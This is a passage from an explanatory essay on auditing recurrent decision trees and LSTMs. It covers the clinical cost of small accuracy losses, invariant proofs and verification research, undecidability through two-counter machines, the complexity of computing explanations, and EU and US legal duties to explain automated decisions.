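A very small drop in AUROC can cause a similar loss. If the risk scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, a model with an AUROC of 0.84 detects about 55% of cases. A model with an AUROC of 0.83 detects about 53%, again missing roughly ten more cases. The gap of 0.049 between logistic regression and boosted trees in Hegselmann and colleagues' results would mean about 40 more missed cases.

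The hospital could avoid the extra misses by lowering the alarm threshold. With an AUROC of 0.83, finding 55% of cases would produce about 1,050 false alarms instead of 950. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to, since a repeat blood test is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary operation.

A difference of ten cases is also hard to detect. Suppose the opaque model finds 30 cases that the readable one misses, and the readable model finds 20 that the opaque one misses. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Even a test on 10,000 patients could fail to show a real loss of this size, and many of the benchmarks above use far fewer.

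Reading a model can also prevent errors that no benchmark measures. If a laboratory starts reporting one result in different units for 5% of patients, about 25 of the 500 cases will have a wrong value. Someone who can see the threshold the model applies to that result is more likely to notice the mistake, but only if they check it.

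## What an auditor can check and what the law requires

Test results cover only the cases tested, but an auditor can prove that some properties hold for every possible sequence. The one-cell tree traced earlier is small enough that an auditor can do this by hand.

### A proof from five leaves

The claim is that once the memory leaves the band from −0.23 to 0.13, the tree never rewrites it. The proof takes two steps:

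1. Only one of the five leaves has an open gate, and a memory outside the band cannot reach that leaf.
2. Every other leaf adds 0, so a memory outside the band keeps its value and is still outside the band at the next step.

The same reasoning applies at every later step. In computer science, an invariant is a property that every update preserves.

The first write takes the memory out of the band unless the first input falls in the narrow range around zero where the tree may store the wrong sign. Once the memory is out of the band, the tree gives the right answer at every later trigger. Marton and Schneider tested only short delays, but the proof covers a delay of a million steps.

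The proof covers the formula, but the software that runs it may behave differently. Many programs represent a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"), and 0 × NaN is NaN. If the software multiplies the closed gate's value, 0, by the tanh term, one missing reading turns the memory into NaN. Ordinary comparisons with NaN are false, so this tree would then output +1 at every trigger.

For a larger tree, software can check any proposed range of memory values. For each leaf, it takes the inputs and in-range memory values that can reach that leaf, calculates the lowest and highest values the leaf can write to each cell, and checks that these are still in the range. Axis-aligned tests make this calculation exact because they restrict each variable separately. A tree with six levels has at most 64 leaves, so the check is quick. Finding a range worth checking may take much longer, and some useful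 properties involve relationships between cells that separate ranges cannot express.

### The same claim for an LSTM

An LSTM's gates never open or close completely, so its stored numbers nearly always change a little. The closest claim an auditor could try to prove is that a stored number keeps its sign. The proof requires bounds on the gates and candidate values for every hidden state the network can reach, and those hidden states depend on earlier gates.

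Suppose an analysis shows that the forget gate is always at least 0.98 and that the new candidate never changes the store by more than 0.01 in one step. In the worst case, a store of 1 loses 2% of its value and another 0.01 at every step, and its sign flips at step 55. This proves that the sign lasts at least 54 steps. The network may keep the sign much longer, for example because it keeps adding to a positive store. But to prove that, the auditor would have to track how the gates and the store depend on each other.

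Some recurrent networks are much easier to verify. In the two-cell network for the delayed-sign task, suppose cell p is at least 0.5 and the next input is between −1 and 1. Then 5p plus the input is at least 1.5, so the new value of p is at least tanh(1.5), or about 0.91. Cell p therefore stays above 0.5 for as long as the inputs stay in that range. This proof is as short as the tree's because p depends only on itself and the input, whereas every gate in a 64-cell LSTM layer reads all 64 cells.

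### Verification of recurrent networks

The simplest way to verify a recurrent network is to copy it once for each time step and treat the copies as one large network without memory. In the worst case, the work needed for verification grows exponentially with the size of the combined network.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes a method that avoids the copies by searching for limits on the value in the network's memory. One example is a network that adds each reading to its memory and replaces any negative result with 0. If readings never exceed 3, the memory cannot exceed 3 after one step or 15 after five. The program looks for limits that grow in proportion to the number of steps, as these do, and proves each one with an existing verifier.

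Jacoby and colleagues tested a verification program on six small speaker-recognition networks, asking whether a slight change to the input could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. The program proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), and the rest were inconclusive. On a smaller network, it handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that copies the network for each step had not finished after 24 hours. These networks used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and they left LSTMs to future work.

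LSTMs are still difficult to verify in 2026. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, fed images to LSTMs with 4 to 32 cells as sequences of one to seven steps. For each image, they increased the size of the allowed changes until a standard method could no longer prove that the prediction would stay the same. They then split the problem into cases and tried again. With 16 cells, the second attempt succeeded for 23 of 27 failed proofs on one-step sequences but only 8 of 50 on seven-step sequences. A failed proof does not show that the network is unreliable, because the method may be too imprecise.

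Exact answers are possible for small ReLU networks. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) calculates every state such a network can reach in a fixed number of steps. The method also works backwards from an outcome, which would let an auditor find all the starting states that lead to a missed alarm. Each neuron that could be on or off adds another choice at every step, and the paper's illustration has 10 hidden neurons and looks five steps ahead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that exact methods work only for small networks and generally need ReLU or similar functions, which rules out ordinary LSTMs.

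### Why the limits grow too wide

The most common shortcut is to keep only a lowest and highest value for each memory cell, which together form a box. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show how this goes wrong. In one of their examples, the memory holds two numbers, a and b, and each step replaces them with

```
new a = 0.6 · (a + b)
new b = 0.6 · (b − a)
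```

The step rotates the point (a, b) and moves it 15% closer to zero. But if we know only that both numbers are between −1 and 1, their sum could be as large as 2, so the new limits are −1.2 and 1.2. After 20 steps without new inputs, the point is at 4% of its original distance from zero, while the box defined by these limits has grown 38-fold. Xie and Alanwar also construct a two-cell LSTM whose true states stay close together when the inputs barely vary, but whose box ends up at least 0.94 wide.

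They found the same problem in trained LSTMs and GRUs that classified film reviews. They measured how large a change to one word's vector they could prove harmless. When the word was 128 or more positions from the end, they could not use boxes to prove even the smallest change harmless. Zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes, still gave some guarantee at 1,024 positions, but usually for much smaller changes than for a word next to the end. Nobody knows whether any description of fixed size can work for gated networks over unlimited time.

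Boxes work much better when each cell depends only on the input and on its own previous value multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. Mamba, a state-space model, and minGRU, a simplified GRU, have this form. Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU-type networks that were 83.7% accurate on average. For 72.2% of reviews, they proved that no combination of allowed synonyms could change the prediction, even when the review follows any number of copies of a similarly altered passage.

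However, the researchers had limited how long these networks could remember, and after 4,096 neutral words the networks held no detectable trace of the review. A ReMeDe tree can in principle avoid this trade-off because a closed gate preserves a value exactly.

Verification research concentrates on networks without memory. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. They list the network types for 25 of the benchmarks, and none of these networks is recurrent. One benchmark uses sensor readings over time to predict when aircraft parts will wear out, but its networks read a fixed window of those readings.

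Engineers who need a guarantee with no time limit sometimes start from the physical system instead. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug dosing, describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts with a proof that a set of allowed actions keeps the system safe forever. A verifier then only has to check single steps, as in the proof for the one-cell tree, to show that the network always chooses an allowed action.

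### Readable steps with unpredictable results

The one-cell tree is easy to verify partly because its memory soon stops changing. A tree that keeps updating its memory can be impossible to predict in the long run, even if every step is readable.

A two-counter machine is a simple model of a computer, with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that can hold whole numbers of any size. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or checks whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't, then specifies the next instruction. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters are enough to run any computer program, given a suitable encoding.

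A ReMeDe tree can imitate this machine if one of its inputs is always 1. With a weight of 1, −1 or 0 on that input, a leaf adds tanh(1), which is about 0.76, or −0.76, or nothing. One memory cell per counter stores the count in units of 0.76. One cell per instruction holds 0.76 if that instruction is next and 0 otherwise. Suppose instruction 3 is "if counter A is zero, go to 5; otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to 4". In the tree, it becomes

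```
cell 3 > 0.4?
└─ yes: A > 0.4?
        ├─ yes: subtract 0.76 from A and cell 3, add 0.76 to cell 4
        └─ no:  subtract 0.76 from cell 3, add 0.76 to cell 5
```

All cells start at 0, and the tree can use this state to start at instruction 1. Suppose the leaf for the last instruction outputs "alarm" and all other leaves output "normal". Then the tree raises an alarm only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will finish, so no method can determine for every tree whether it will ever raise an alarm.

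Because a tree can run any program, someone can understand every rule in it and still not know what it will eventually do. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can also run any program, so this is no reason to prefer them.

The argument requires exact arithmetic and counters that can grow without limit. If the tree runs for a limited time, an auditor can run it to the end and see whether it raises an alarm. If the memory has finitely many possible values, it must eventually return to an earlier one. With a constant input, the tree then repeats itself, so an auditor can stop at the first repeated value.

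Real software always has finite memory, but five 32-bit cells have about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations, far too many to try. Designers could limit each cell to a few values. Five cells with three values each have only 243 combinations, so software could work out which combinations can follow each one. The standard version of POETREE already has a memory this small.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

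Even when an exact answer exists, finding it may take too long. Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by the work needed to answer particular questions about their predictions. Their results are for models with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question about a prediction | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | NP-complete |
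| Do these known values settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that settles it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing values give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the other entries, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

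To answer the first question, a program can count the changes needed to reach each leaf of the tree that gives a different answer. In the pump tree, a temperature of 85, a pressure of 4 and a vibration of 0.1 lead to "check". Raising either the pressure above 5 or the vibration above 0.3 would change the answer to "alarm", so one change is enough.

A recurrent tree may lose this advantage. It can compute parity with four leaves and one memory cell, but an ordinary tree for the same task grows exponentially with the length of the string. A method that is fast on ordinary trees could therefore be useless if the recurrent tree must first be converted into one.

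*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk et al., 2025) proves that several kinds of exact Shapley value are fast to compute for weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers. It also proves that no fast method exists for recurrent ReLU networks unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. A recurrent tree with a finite memory and a fixed set of input symbols is an automaton, so the fast methods could apply to it.

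Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asks how hard it is to check a rule extracted from a network, such as "if x₁ is between 1 and 2, the output is at least 1". For ReLU networks without memory, checking such a rule is co-NP-complete. The proof constructs a network whose output reaches 1 exactly when a given logical formula has a solution, so checking the rule "the output is always below 1" means deciding whether the formula has a solution, a famously hard problem. Recurrent networks with several layers are at least as hard to check, because over a single step they behave like networks without memory.

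Wurm also proves that the problem is hard for networks that use only 0s and 1s, but the difficulty in that proof comes from a complicated condition in the rule. The same argument would apply to decision trees. But if the condition is a simple range for each variable, a program only needs to check the leaves that inputs within those ranges can reach.

All these results describe the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Jacoby and colleagues' 2,850 queries took a median of 5.4 seconds, although the slowest took over an hour and a half.

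### EU law on automated decisions

The main legal duties to explain a decision do not require a readable model. They differ in what the explanation has to contain.

In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to say to what extent different data would have changed the result.

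A readable model is therefore neither necessary nor always sufficient to pass the court's test. A printout of a recurrent tree with 40 nodes and five memory cells might well fail, while a post-hoc statement such as "with no missed payments in the past year, you would have been accepted" could pass. Anyone with access to the model can check that statement by running the changed record through it, even if the model is an LSTM. But an explanation that hides a variable the model relies on, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail example, should fail, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did.

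Companies cannot avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. The right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it probably would not apply when a nurse uses an alarm as one piece of evidence.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The apartment-price experiments suggest that showing users a model's weights would not be enough. Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the system's role in it. Neither article specifies a type of model, so a post-hoc explanation is acceptable if it meets their requirements.

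Article 86 applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but to nothing outside that list. A medical device that predicts sepsis would usually be high-risk under a different part of the Act, so patients would not have the right that Article 86 grants.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13 and 86. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date. However, the rules that define high-risk systems were also postponed, so it is unclear what anyone can claim under Article 86 before December 2027.

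### US law on refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, entitle people to the specific main reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without further detail.

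The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system, and allows others that give similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the largest shortfalls. These are attribution scores with different baselines, and they can disagree. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for length of employment:

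| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for employment | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 18 | 24 | Income, by 8 points |
| All applicants | 22 | 40 | Employment, by 20 points |

Lenders may also use post-hoc explanations of more complex models if the reasons are accurate. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that lenders must be able to validate these explanations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from such guidance.

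An applicant would not understand "Memory cell 3 was above 0.4", so a lender that used a sequence model would also have to trace the value back to its source, such as a payment missed in March. In a recurrent tree, the lender could look up when the cell last changed and which inputs the leaf used. In an LSTM, every earlier input may have changed the cell slightly, so the lender would need attribution scores and some way to show that they were accurate.

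### What each kind of evidence supports

An auditor may want to know more than the law requires a company to disclose. What they can conclude depends on the evidence they have:

| Evidence | What an auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The path one case takes through a readable tree | Which tests led to the output | How the tree treats other cases, and what unnamed memory cells mean |
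| An invariant proved from the tree's leaves | The property holds for sequences of any length | Whether the software matches the tree |
| Proved limits on a network's states | The property holds for the inputs covered, usually for a fixed number of steps | What happens in longer sequences |
| A failed proof | Nothing about the model | Whether the property holds |
| A counterexample that the model confirms | The property is false | How often it fails |
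| A surrogate or extracted automaton with high fidelity | Its outputs usually match the model's on similar cases | Whether the model uses the same variables, and what it does in rare cases |
| Attribution scores | Which inputs to investigate | Whether the scores are faithful, especially if the model's owner could have manipulated them |
| A changed record run through the model | How that change affects the output | The effect of other changes |
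| Accuracy on new cases | How often the model is right on similar cases | Why it is right, and how it handles rare cases |
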